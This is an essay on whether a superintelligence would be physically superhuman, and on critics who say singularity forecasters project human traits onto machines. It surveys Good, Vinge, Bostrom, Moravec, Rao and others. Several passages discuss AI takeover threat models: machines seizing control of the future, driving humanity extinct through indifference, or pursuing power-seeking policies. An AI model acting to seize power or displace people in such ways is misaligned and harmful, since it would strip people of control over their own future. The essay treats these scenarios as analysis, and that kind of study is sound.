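# Would a superintelligence also be physically superhuman? The charge of projection in singularity forecasts

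## What superintelligence means, and what counts as a physical trait

The technological singularity is a forecast event in which an intelligence greater than human intelligence appears on Earth and changes the world so fast that the human era ends, or that nobody living beforehand can predict what follows. Forecasters usually expect this intelligence to be a computer system, commonly called a superintelligence. In most versions of the forecast, superintelligent systems then replace humanity in some way, and they succeed because they think better than people do.

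Critics suspect that forecasters have imagined humanity's successor by enlarging the features humans are proudest of. Humans surpass other animals in thinking, and the imagined successor surpasses humans in thinking too. These critics ask why the successor should not be stronger, faster or tougher instead, or as well. Defenders of the forecasts reply that a superintelligence does not need a superior body, because intelligence is the trait that decides who replaces whom. Both sides rely on the words "superintelligence", "physical" and "replace", which all have more than one meaning in this literature.

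### Definitions of a superior mind

An early definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument does not depend on the machine's body. A machine that could design a better chip but could not hold a soldering iron would still fit the definition. Good does use the word "embodiment", but he means the way a brain or a machine physically stores memory and meaning.

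Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its present sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he noted that John von Neumann had already used the word for the accelerating progress of technology. Vinge tied it to a narrower cause, the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence", and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw several routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly. These routes lead to different bodies. A computer is a cabinet of electronics and a network has no single body, while people with improved brains would presumably keep the bodies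 they were born with.

Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run very fast might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. Both grades describe how the entity thinks, and neither implies anything about physical abilities such as how quickly it could move.

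The term "superintelligence" owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people "in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed the wording slightly, to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints this later version in a list of competing definitions. Bostrom deliberately left the hardware open. The superintelligence he described in 1998 could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or "cultured cortical tissue" (brain cells grown in a dish).

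Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. Good's machine has to beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, whereas Bostrom's "practically" and "virtually" allow a few exceptions. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher standard, describing artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. All of these definitions compare intellectual abilities. The DeepMind paper explicitly excludes robotics from its scope in a footnote, though it acknowledges there that an AI system's interfaces with the world "will also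 matter greatly".

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Good, Vinge and Bostrom compare machines with people but largely take for granted what the comparison measures. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define it. They examined more than 70 existing definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they condensed what they took to be the common core into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The measure had to apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat-bots, so they did not tie it to particular senses or hardware.

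In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends a symbol from a fixed list, for instance left, right, up or down. The environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over the set $E$ of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed bound:

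$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most, though complex ones still count. Because no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave building a workable test to later research.

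The agent in this formula has no body. It is a rule, $\pi$, that gives the next action based on the history so far, and whatever turns that action into motion belongs to the environment, $\mu$. If "up" raises a feather in one environment and a ten-tonne load in another, the difference in lifting power is a difference in $\mu$, because $\pi$ is the same in both.

In ordinary speech, though, an ability to achieve goals sounds a good deal like power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper on the behaviour of ideal agents, defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". Legg and Hutter keep the agent constant and vary the environment, whereas power depends on how well an agent could achieve many different goals from one state of one environment. A prisoner in chains has lost most of her power, and the paper itself uses physical restraint as its example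 of having little power. She has lost no intelligence, because the chains are a feature of one environment and Legg and Hutter's measure sums over all of them. Anyone who quotes Legg and Hutter's sentence and forgets the range of environments has substituted power for intelligence, as critics accuse the forecasters of doing.

### Physical traits and physical capability

A crane operator can lift ten tonnes, but using the crane doesn't make her stronger. Strength is a physical trait, meaning a property of her own body, as are speed, endurance, dexterity, toughness, ability to heal and range of senses. Lifting ten tonnes is a physical capability, meaning an effect she can bring about by any means, including tools, robots and people who act for her. A test of her strength would therefore exclude the crane, while a test of her capability would let her use everything she can command.

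The claim that a superintelligence would be "physically superhuman" can mean either that its body would be better than a human body or that it could get more done in the physical world than humans can. If enough machines or people carried out its instructions, a system with no moving parts might be superhuman in the second sense yet have no superhuman physical trait except perhaps durability.

Where a machine's body ends is partly a matter of convention. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that a brain-like network could learn as a child does if somebody connected it to cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs. An arm permanently wired to such a system is much like a limb, while a robot that the system rents by the hour is much like the crane. If one program controls a thousand robots, there may be no good answer to where its body ends, and it makes more sense to ask what the whole arrangement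 can do.

Speed is also hard to classify. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom pointed out that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Switching speed is literally a property of the hardware, but if it counted as a physical trait, every fast computer would already be physically superhuman and the question would be trivial. It makes more sense to treat speed of calculation as a cognitive trait and speed of movement as a physical one.

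People who design intelligence tests have faced the same choice. Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times, hearing and physical coordination. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first of the modern kind, used more complex mental tasks, and its results predicted children's performance at school. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted human test batteries to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the human level. Their tests are mostly mental, like Binet's, and they deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But their battery includes vision, hearing, simple reaction time, and the speed and accuracy of moving a mouse pointer. The line between mental and physical traits is therefore somewhat unclear for perception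 and reaction speed, but strength, endurance, toughness and self-repair are physical under any definition.

### Three questions about the body

"Would a superintelligence also be physically superhuman?" is really three questions:

- Does the concept of superintelligence logically entail a superhuman body, as the concept of a triangle entails three sides?
- Would a superintelligence in practice acquire such a body, because it built one or because people built one for it?
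- Would it need such a body in order to replace humanity?

A superintelligence might acquire superhuman robot bodies because they are useful, even if the definition of superintelligence doesn't require them and even if it could have replaced humanity without them.

Superintelligence does not logically entail physical superiority. One coherent case of the first without the second is enough to show this, and Bostrom's cortical tissue is such a case. We can imagine brain cells in a dish, with one cable in and one cable out, that reason better than any human being about physics, law, military strategy and other people's feelings. The tissue cannot lift anything, and it would die if a technician forgot the nutrient solution. Yet it satisfies Good's definition (if a dish of cells counts as a machine) and both of Bostrom's, and the description is consistent. It does need the cables, because an agent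 in Legg and Hutter's framework has to exchange signals with its environment, but exchanging signals does not require muscles.

Some philosophers and roboticists would say that a superintelligence in a dish is impossible because thinking depends on a body that senses and acts. That objection doesn't apply to Vinge's biological route, since a woman whose intellect biologists had greatly improved would still have an ordinary body. To defend the claim that superintelligence entails physical superiority, someone would have to show that superior thinking requires a *superior* body, which is a much stronger claim than that thinking requires a body.

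Not everyone restricts the term to cognition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, applies it to systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". Folding clothes and driving a car are tasks, and the paper's appendix lists both among the things AI may master late. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also reprints, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and much valuable work is manual. Definitions this wide make physical capability part of superintelligence, but they don't require a particular kind of body, since a system that directs rented robots to fold the laundry has still done the task.

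So even on the wide definitions, a superintelligence need not be physically superhuman. The dish can be described coherently, but that does not show it could be built. A critic of the forecasts can also still object that the dispute is about whether to define humanity's successor by its mind in the first place.

### Three senses of replacement

Vinge's essay moves quickly between several possible fates for humanity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. He also argued that people may lose control over the future, since a machine of Good's kind would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He called physical extinction another possibility, and added that it might not be the scariest.

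Replacement in work means that machines do the jobs and production no longer depends on human labour. Replacement in control means that events no longer depend on human decisions. Humans might not notice this loss, and in one of Vinge's kinder scenarios the humans who stay as they are still appear to be masters of godlike slaves. Replacement in existence means that no humans are left.

Humans could lose their jobs without losing control, and lose control without going extinct. People who live in comfort while machines do all the work, but who still give the orders, have lost only their jobs. Chimpanzees survive in a world that another species runs. Extinction would end both human work and human control, but it could happen while everybody still had a job. A body may also matter more in some of these cases than in others, since whatever replaces a bricklayer needs a way to move bricks, while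 whatever replaces a head of government could rely on people who obey it.

Human self-enhancement fits none of the three neatly. Vinge thought the best anyone could ask for was that humans "would become their own successors" in this way. Whether that would replace humanity depends on whether the enhanced beings still count as human, and Vinge wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so far could have for the one it started as.

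## The projection argument

Vinge, Good and Bostrom all made a living by thinking, and all described humanity's successor by how well it thinks. Critics of the singularity doubt that this is a coincidence and accuse the forecasters of projection, which means attributing to an imagined being traits, or a ranking of traits, drawn from their own species or self-image.

The complaint is far older than computers. Some 2,500 years ago the Greek poet Xenophanes wrote that if horses and oxen had hands and could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and oxen. Modern critics say much the same about superintelligence, usually in passing, in the middle of a wider quarrel about AI. None of the critics who appear below sets out every step, so these premises are a reconstruction from several authors:

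1. Human abilities such as reasoning, speech, dexterity and endurance occur together because one lineage evolved them in one body.
2. Forecasters take this set of abilities, or the part of it they prize, and enlarge it to picture humanity's successor.
3. Nothing makes the set hold together in another kind of being.
4. So the forecast superman (a human being with selected traits enlarged) reflects the forecaster, and we have no reason to expect such a being.

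Dan Bruiger sets out the biology behind the argument in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), an essay on the aims of AI research. He describes natural intelligence as, ultimately, the capacity to survive and breed. Most of a natural brain's activity goes to running a body, and only a tiny fraction goes to formal thought. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, so a hominid probably needed both capable hands and good planning to avoid starving. Forecasters have no reason to deny this biology.

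How forecasters use the human set is more contentious. *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (World of Weird Things, 2011) describes repeatedly asking people to define a superhumanly intelligent machine and getting answers that all seemed to come down to doing everything humans do, but faster. Bruiger thinks forecasters are more selective. In his view, the "mind in general" of AI theory is based on isolated features of human performance, mostly the skills that modern society prizes and psychometric tests measure, rather than generalised from the minds that exist on Earth. He calls the result anthropocentric, culture-bound and even specific to a generation.

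Neither description fits every forecaster. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" meant more than a faster human mind, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence applies to flies as well as people. A critic could answer that Legg and Hutter distilled the measure from earlier definitions written mostly with humans in mind.

### Joining and ranking

Enlarging every human trait is a different mistake from enlarging only a favourite one. Someone who imagines a superintelligence as a tireless android with perfect balance and steel hands makes the first mistake. They assume that a superhuman mind comes with a superhuman body because minds come with bodies in humans, the one very clever species they know. But nothing ties mental superiority to physical superiority in a machine.

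A forecaster who imagines a superintelligence as a rack of computers does not assume that superior intelligence comes with a superior body. A critic can still complain that, because he makes his living with his mind, he ranks the mind above strength, toughness, fertility and every other trait that might let one kind of creature displace another.

The objection to assuming that abilities found together in humans must occur together in other beings does not apply to forecasters who leave the body out of their definitions. If those abilities can occur separately, a superhuman mind could exist without superhuman muscles. Good and Bostrom could therefore accept premise 3. The objection does apply to people who assume that a superintelligence must also be strong and quick. It applies equally to a critic who finds it odd that the forecasts leave out strength, because that critic also expects intelligence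 and strength to go together.

The complaint about ranking applies to Good and Bostrom, but premise 3 doesn't support it, because whether one ability can exist without another doesn't determine which matters most. The critic needs a different premise, for instance that there is no reason beyond the forecaster's self-regard to think intelligence decides which population displaces another. Nobody can establish that premise by studying forecasters, because it is a claim about how displacement works.

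### Clever people on the importance of cleverness

In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2021) makes the complaint about ranking most directly. He thinks clever people overestimate how much cleverness matters, and he attributes the error to what he calls "egocentric extrapolation".

Rao models his argument on an old one about God. People notice that the Earth suits human life remarkably well and conclude that a God made it for them. According to Rao, this God is an enlarged version of their own image of themselves as the cause of things. But no God is needed to explain why the Earth suits us, because on a planet that didn't, nobody would be around to wonder about it.

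Rao then applies the same pattern to the future. A certain class of people does well in present-day civilisation because it happens to reward what they are good at. They assume this arrangement is permanent, imagine going from temporarily successful humans to permanently successful superhumans, and worry that machines will get there first. Rao says that in a civilisation with another pattern, these people would not be around to worry about superintelligence, and some other group would be worrying instead.

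Rao thinks only a few traits tempt people into projection, and he names intelligence, physical strength, adversarial cunning and beauty. He says he is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams but does not lie awake fearing that somebody will discover the ultimate world-destroying diagram. Since strength is on his list, his theory implies that people who rely on physical strength for their living would forecast a stronger successor. One could test this by comparing the successors that athletes, soldiers and mathematicians imagine. Rao makes no such comparison, so his explanation remains a plausible guess.

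We can check part of the projection argument against the critics themselves. Rao makes his living from intellectual work as much as Bostrom does, but he does not rank intelligence first, so making a living this way is evidently not enough to produce that ranking.

Rao offers one piece of evidence that the ranking is wrong. People with record IQ scores often have sad or unimpressive life stories, which suggests to him that intelligence brings diminishing returns even in our own environment. But these are anecdotes about individuals. A person with a record IQ still has one body and one lifetime, and lives in the same society as everyone else, so we can infer little from her career about what a whole population of much better minds could do.

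Bruiger also thinks that AI theorists overvalue reasoning, but he gives a different explanation. He says that language and formal reasoning matter so much to modern people because these skills give an advantage in dominating nature, other creatures and other human groups. He means this as a criticism, but a defender of the forecasts could accept the explanation, because in a dispute about who will replace whom, an advantage in domination is a good reason to rank a trait first.

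### The quantity of the moment

Alexander Chislenko, a futurist who himself expected a post-human world, attributed forecasters' choice of what to project to fashion. Commenting on Vinge's singularity in 1998, he observed that people pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak, since that is the hottest trend of the day. They first watched the human population, which for some time followed a hyperbolic curve (one that reaches infinity at a finite date). When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space. They moved on to the memory and speed of computers before space travel had slowed. Each time, people saw the whole history of the world as a preparation for the explosion of that one quantity, and forgot having felt the same about the last one.

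Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A boy 1.25 metres tall would need about ten years. The arithmetic is right, but the forecast is absurd because it ignores what makes children grow and stop growing. Chislenko wrote that extending a trend without analysing its mechanism is "just a mental exercise".

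He also doubted that increasing the favourite quantity would give people what they wanted from it. If programmers can model the intelligence of a small insect now, and have a million times the memory and speed in forty years, they will be able to run many such models very fast. To model greater intelligence, they would also need better methods of design.

Chislenko argues that forecasters put the mind first because computers were the exciting technology of the time, and that a boom in robotics or genetic engineering might lead them to put the body first. This explanation is better supported than vanity because he can point to four successive favourites, though all four come from one man's recollection.

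The argument is weak because a change of favourites does not make every favourite equally bad. Computer memory and speed, unlike a boy's height, kept growing for decades after Chislenko wrote. Good's forecast also did not depend on extending a curve, because his intelligence explosion has a mechanism, which is what Chislenko asked for. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* nevertheless describes Good's ideas as mathematical extrapolations rather than empirical observations, and says they came to be treated as prophecy because people repeated them so often. Good's mechanism was an untested hypothesis in 1965, since nobody had watched a machine design a better machine, but its repetition is not evidence for or against it.

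### Super versions of our own minds

The longest treatment of projection is also by Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from the GPT-3 period. By "hyperanthropomorphic projection" he means attributing to AI "super" versions of traits we perceive in ourselves, in poorly theorised and often ill-posed ways. His examples are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence, which are all mental traits. He does not list strength, speed or toughness, so his definition does not cover the mistake of giving a superintelligence a superhuman body.

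Rao calls the items on his list "pseudo-traits" because he thinks the words point towards something real without describing it well enough to support an argument. He thinks that thing is experience. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is something it is like to be a bat, for the bat. For Rao, a claim about a super-mind makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that mind, and if its experience involves richer contact with reality than ours.

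He then reconstructs how forecasters go wrong. They skip the question of experience and start with intelligence. They take some measurable component of it, such as how many moves ahead a program can look in the board game Go, and extend the trend. They then infer intelligence from that measurement, so a program that looks twice as many moves ahead counts as twice as intelligent. They assume that other mental traits, such as sentience, are growing in parallel. Finally, they give the composite a name, such as "AGI" or "superintelligence", and argue about how it would behave.

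The forecaster Rao describes assumes that because sentience and problem-solving occur together in people, a machine that gains one will gain the other. This assumption of parallel lines is the mistake of joining again, this time with two mental traits. Rao's objection is a good one against anybody who reasons that way, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom, whose 1998 definition of superintelligence explicitly left open whether such a system would be conscious.

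Rao mocks inferring a trait from a measurement with the example of a printed bus timetable, which arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead and would therefore be smarter than a passenger who cannot memorise it. (Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, objects for related reasons to drawing intelligence as a single scale.) The example works against equating intelligence with looking ahead. But a timetable cannot adjust to events as a Go program adjusts to its opponent's moves. As a reader pointed out in *A philosophical argument against "the AI-fear"*, a discussion of Rao's essay on the forum LessWrong, if workmen close a road next Monday, the timetable will be wrong and will stay wrong.

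Other readers in that discussion thought Rao had missed their position altogether. One gave up partway through because the essay seemed to be about consciousness, which "has very little to do with AI fears as commonly described on LessWrong". People there mostly fear what a system might do, and a system without experiences could presumably still do it. Another reader asked why a machine could beat every human at chess but not at politics, war or conquest.

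Near the end of his essay, Rao suggests how a super-mind could become a coherent idea. Designers would give the AI a location in space, a boundary, and a material body whose condition it cares about, in practice by training it in something like a robot. Rao's proposal requires only some kind of body, not a superior one. He thinks reaching a coherent super-mind this way is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

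Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who admitted he had only skimmed the essay, replied on LessWrong that this concedes nearly everything. If a powerful AI needs a robot body, people can train AI in robot bodies, and eventually they will. A virtual body in a simulation might even be enough. Training with a body would not make such a system harmless.

Rao answered, in the comments under his own essay, that an agent's power to act in the world does not grow in proportion to its computing power. He thinks it levels off, and that humans are already close to the point where it does. If he is right, forecasters are wrong to expect much from a superior mind. But this is an empirical claim, and the argument for it no longer involves projection or Nagel's bat.

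### Alpha males, bug-eyed monsters and a chess computer

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the narrower charge that people who fear a machine takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence, because they assume that a very intelligent being would want to dominate. This charge concerns motives, not abilities. A machine could be stronger and cleverer than any human without wanting to dominate anyone, and a physically weak machine could still want to. Even if Pinker is right, it remains an open question whether a superintelligence would have or need a superior body.

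Forecasters mostly accept the warning against projection but deny that it applies to them. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) says that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed accounts of the singularity reject the story of a robot uprising, and that anthropomorphic bias is a recurring theme in the literature on AI safety. The danger in these accounts is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, much as people who like bacon are indifferent to pigs kept in cramped cages, or as hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to. Eden also complains that critics often attack film plots and attribute them to authors who had distanced themselves from such stories.

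Eden's own examples involve some projection. He suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the more intelligent party may be, but his evidence is how one species, humans, treats pigs, minks and ants. A critic in Pinker's position could fairly ask why a machine should resemble us in that respect either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, reject human analogies even when those analogies support their conclusion. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the argument that AIs will resent their unpaid work and take revenge. They say this argument fails because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes people vengeful. They compare the mistake to old pulp magazine covers,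 which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women but never men carrying off giant bugs. The illustrators presumably put themselves in the monster's place, found the woman attractive, and didn't ask why a giant insect would.

Yudkowsky and Soares think sceptics about AI make the same mistake. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov declared that no machine would ever beat him, because winning required intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match and lost the next one in 1997. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions without any imagination or passion for chess. The search turned up moves that a human would find by inspiration, because such moves tended to win. On this reading, Kasparov had pictured a machine as a human player with some parts missing, and expected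 it to play as badly as such a human would. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to expecting a robot arm to fail because it contains no blood.

The chess case supports premise 3, since strong play goes with intuition in people, but Deep Blue played strongly without it. But the case also means that critics who say a machine could not replace us without a body or feelings like ours have to show that the body or feelings serve a function that nothing else could.

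These warnings against anthropomorphism do not answer the complaint about ranking. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against attributing human emotions, tastes and styles of thinking to AI, but a forecaster can avoid this and still assume that intelligence matters more than anything else. Knowing about a bias also does not prove that one has escaped it.

### "Human, but more so"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" itself, which she takes to mean "human, but more so". She points out that nobody calls cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman, although both travel faster than any human has ever run. Her model of the superhuman is Superman, who far exceeds our ideals of physical, intellectual and moral strength, and who also loves, grieves and doubts. A rocket can fly and a forklift can move heavy things, but neither is superhuman,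 and in her view neither is a machine that outperforms people at many tasks but feels nothing.

Rao thinks forecasters imagine superintelligence as too human, while Vallor thinks they leave out most of what makes people human and then call what remains superhuman. She believes this is harmful because it leads people to see themselves as slow machines for completing tasks.

In September 2023 she put the objection to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He asked whether she did not think that her brain was a machine, and why a machine made of silicon should be unable to perform any of the brain's computations. That would answer somebody who doubted that machines can match brains. Vallor was asking why matching us at computation should count as surpassing us as human beings. (Bengio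 returned to her question later in the session and seemed to her to be looking for common ground.)

Forecasters could drop the flattering word "superhuman" and make the same forecast by predicting "a system that outperforms people at almost everything". Vallor's objection to the word therefore doesn't refute the forecast, and she agrees with Bengio about the dangers of putting powerful and unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence.

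It does explain how people can assume, without noticing, that a superhuman AI has a body. A person who hears "superhuman AI" and thinks of Superman has added muscles and a moral character that are not in Bengio's definition. Her usage also narrows "physically superhuman" to the first of its two meanings, a better human body, so a forklift would not qualify however much it lifts.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

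Even if the critics are right that every forecaster of a superior mind is a clever person who overrates cleverness, the forecast might still be true. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A man whose father died of lung cancer may suspect he has a tumour because of that death, and a scan may still find one. A commenter who largely agreed with Rao made the same point. The commenter described imagined AGIs as monsters, with some human traits magnified and the compensating ones removed, but added that they could also be real dangers.

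The origin of a belief still matters. If fear is the man's only reason for thinking he has a tumour, he should not conclude that he has one, since he would be just as afraid without it. A critic can likewise argue that clever people would rank intelligence first whether or not it deserved to be first, so their confidence is not evidence. This argument is legitimate, and it removes one reason for believing the forecast, which is that many brilliant people believe it, but it does not affect any other reasons. Good's opinion of himself is not a premise of his argument for an intelligence explosion, and a reader can check the steps of that argument without knowing who wrote them.

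Forecasters can also use the argument against their critics. Critics may dismiss a forecast because they dislike the thought of a rival to humanity, whether or not the forecast is sound.

*About the "Singularity"* (2013), a post on the blog of the literary magazine Kenyon Review, argues that to ask whether the futurist Ray Kurzweil's Singularity is an accurate depiction of the future is "to mistake the nature of prophecy". The post says such prophecies represent what their creators and admirers really think about the nature and potential of human beings. That may be true, but a forecast can reflect its creator's beliefs and still come true. Vinge put dates on his forecast, so it can turn out right or wrong in a way that a novel cannot.

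### What the critics still have to show

None of these replies refutes the claim that human abilities have a shared evolutionary origin. The claim explains why people have both minds and hands, but critics need it to explain more. Only a comparison with other animals can show whether other lineages acquired one without the other.

The charge that forecasters enlarge every human trait can be checked against what they wrote. It fails against Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence, which leave the body out. A writer can leave the body out of a definition and still picture one a few pages later, but critics would need to quote those pages.

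"Nothing makes the set hold together" is too strong, because engineers can deliberately reproduce some human abilities together, by training a program on human writing or giving a robot hands, and a very capable mind might design a body for itself. Brain tissue in a dish does show that a superior mind without a superior body is conceivable, and Deep Blue shows that at least one combination of human abilities has been separated in practice. Critics can fairly say that no law of nature guarantees the combination, but how far the abilities separate in real machines has to be measured.

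The complaint about ranking needs the most evidence, because the critic has to show that some other trait decides who displaces whom, or that no single trait does. Bruiger describes how self-replicating machines without sentience might survive in a broader range of environments than living things can, compete with them for resources, and displace them, much like a virus able to spread to other planets. Such machines would prevail because of their toughness and ability to reproduce. A defender of the forecasts would reply that somebody has to design the machines first, and that designing them takes intelligence.

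## What forecasters and storytellers said about superhuman bodies

If forecasters imagine humanity's successor by enlarging every human trait, their writings should contain superhuman bodies as well as superhuman minds. Some of them do. In some forecasts the body is a premise, and the forecast fails without it. In others, a superintelligence or its makers build the body once the mind exists. Many authors leave bodies out. The charge of joining mind and body is fair only against an author who assumes that a superintelligence would have a superhuman body because its mind is superhuman.

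### Big brains and strong men

Storytellers have often given superior minds feeble bodies. In November 1893 H. G. Wells published "The Man of the Year Million" in the *Pall Mall Gazette*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wells, H G* calls it the most ambitious and important of his early articles. Wells attributes the forecast to an invented professor, who reasons that people now do by wit and machinery what they once did with their muscles. The professor argues that trams make it pointless to run fast, and that a man who devotes himself to athletics does badly in examinations and business and fails to marry. He therefore predicts that our distant descendants will have enormous brains and shrivelled muscles. They will feed by floating in a basin of nutritive fluid and move by hopping on their hands, which will have stayed strong because the brain still needs them. *Literature in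 Mind*, a study of Wells and the figure of the mad scientist, recounts that the magazine *Punch* mocked the idea with a poem and a sketch.

Wells's professor ranks the mind first, calling man "the creature of the brain", but he expects the body to get worse as the mind gets better.

Wells also imagined humans losing to rivals with advantages other than intelligence. In "The Extinction of Man", another essay of the 1890s, he blamed human egotism for the belief that nothing could displace us, and he proposed candidates including giant crabs able to hunt on land and in the sea, octopuses that preyed on bathers, swarming ants, and a new disease. He credited the ants with some intelligence, but his crabs would win by size, pugnacity and the ability to retreat into the water. Seventy years before Good described an ultraintelligent machine, a popular writer could evidently complain that people overrate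 their favourite trait.

Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, who created Superman, first used the name for a man of no unusual strength. In their story "The Reign of the Superman" (1933), a chemist picks a vagrant out of a bread line and gives him a potion that makes him telepathic. The vagrant sets out to rule the world, but the potion wears off and he returns to the bread line. The strong Superman, whom Vallor takes as her model of the superhuman, did not appear until 1938. A year later Siegel and Shuster gave him an enemy called the Ultra-Humanite, a criminal with a brilliant mind and a crippled body.

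These stories show that popular writers readily imagined a superior mind without a superior body well before anyone forecast a singularity, though a handful of stories cannot represent all of fiction.

### Moravec's four generations of robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) that robots would "surpass humanity in mind and body" in about fifty years. He imagined general-purpose machines, which he called universal robots, developing over four generations of about a decade each.

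First-generation robots (2000 to 2010) would find their way around a building and handle everyday objects. They would have the brain power of a reptile and, when running a typical program, "the personality of a washing machine". Second-generation robots (2010 to 2020) would learn from reward and punishment. If part of a kitchen was too cramped for its usual movements, such a robot would find its own solution after several false starts. Its owner could also train it by saying "good!" or "bad!". Third-generation robots (2020 to 2030) would simulate the world around them, so they could practise a task many times in simulation before attempting it, and could learn a job by watching somebody do it. Fourth-generation robots (2030 to 2040) would also reason. If told that water was running in the bathtub, such a robot would work out that the tub was going to overflow and would turn off the tap.

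Moravec assumed that intelligent machines would have bodies, because he thought the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from building machines that had to see and move. He knew that reasoning programs were far ahead of robots in 1994, and he expected software companies to go on improving the programs separately until they were "quite superhuman". But those programs worked from small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared for them. To reason about a real kitchen, a program would need to know whether there was a knife on the counter, and Moravec expected it to get this from a robot's own simulation of its surroundings.

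He also had a practical reason for giving the first robots a size, shape and strength similar to ours. They would have to climb our stairs and reach into our cupboards. This is a much better reason for a humanoid robot than the assumption that intelligent things look like us, because an engineer who had never met a human but had the floor plans of our houses might well choose a similar design.

A critic could more plausibly accuse Moravec of projecting the history of animals onto robots. He says that robotics is imitating the evolution of animal minds, and his generations of robots run from reptile to mammal to primate to human. Perception and movement come first and reasoning comes last because that was the order in our ancestry. Engineers don't have to follow that order, and programs trained on human writing have since learned to discuss overflowing bathtubs without first learning to walk.

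Moravec's dates come from computing. He observed that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. That is a factor of about 32 per decade:

$$\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$$

Moravec's four generations of robots need 1,000, 30,000, 1 million and 30 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so each needs 30 to 33 times as much computing power as the one before. His timetable follows the trend in computing power, with each generation matched to an animal. He projected no similar trend for motors, batteries or fingers, because he thought the necessary components already existed in laboratories. Chislenko's objection to extending a trend without analysing its mechanism therefore applies to Moravec, the forecaster who took bodies most seriously. Moravec thought second-generation robots might become the largest industry on Earth, but this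 had not happened by the end of the 2010s.

In Moravec's forecast, the first robots would have human-like strength, and even the fourth generation would have "the general competence of human beings". Superhuman bodies would come later, when robots design their own successors. On Earth, robots would serve as sentries that never sleep and bodyguards that feel no fear. They would have a larger advantage in space, where the sunlight and vacuum suit electronics and machinery but kill living things. Moravec imagined former humans and former companies there, which he called "Exes", growing to the size of planets and often deliberately redesigning their own form.

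In Moravec's account, a human-level mind requires a serviceable body, and in the long run better minds produce better bodies. He does not infer better bodies from better minds alone.

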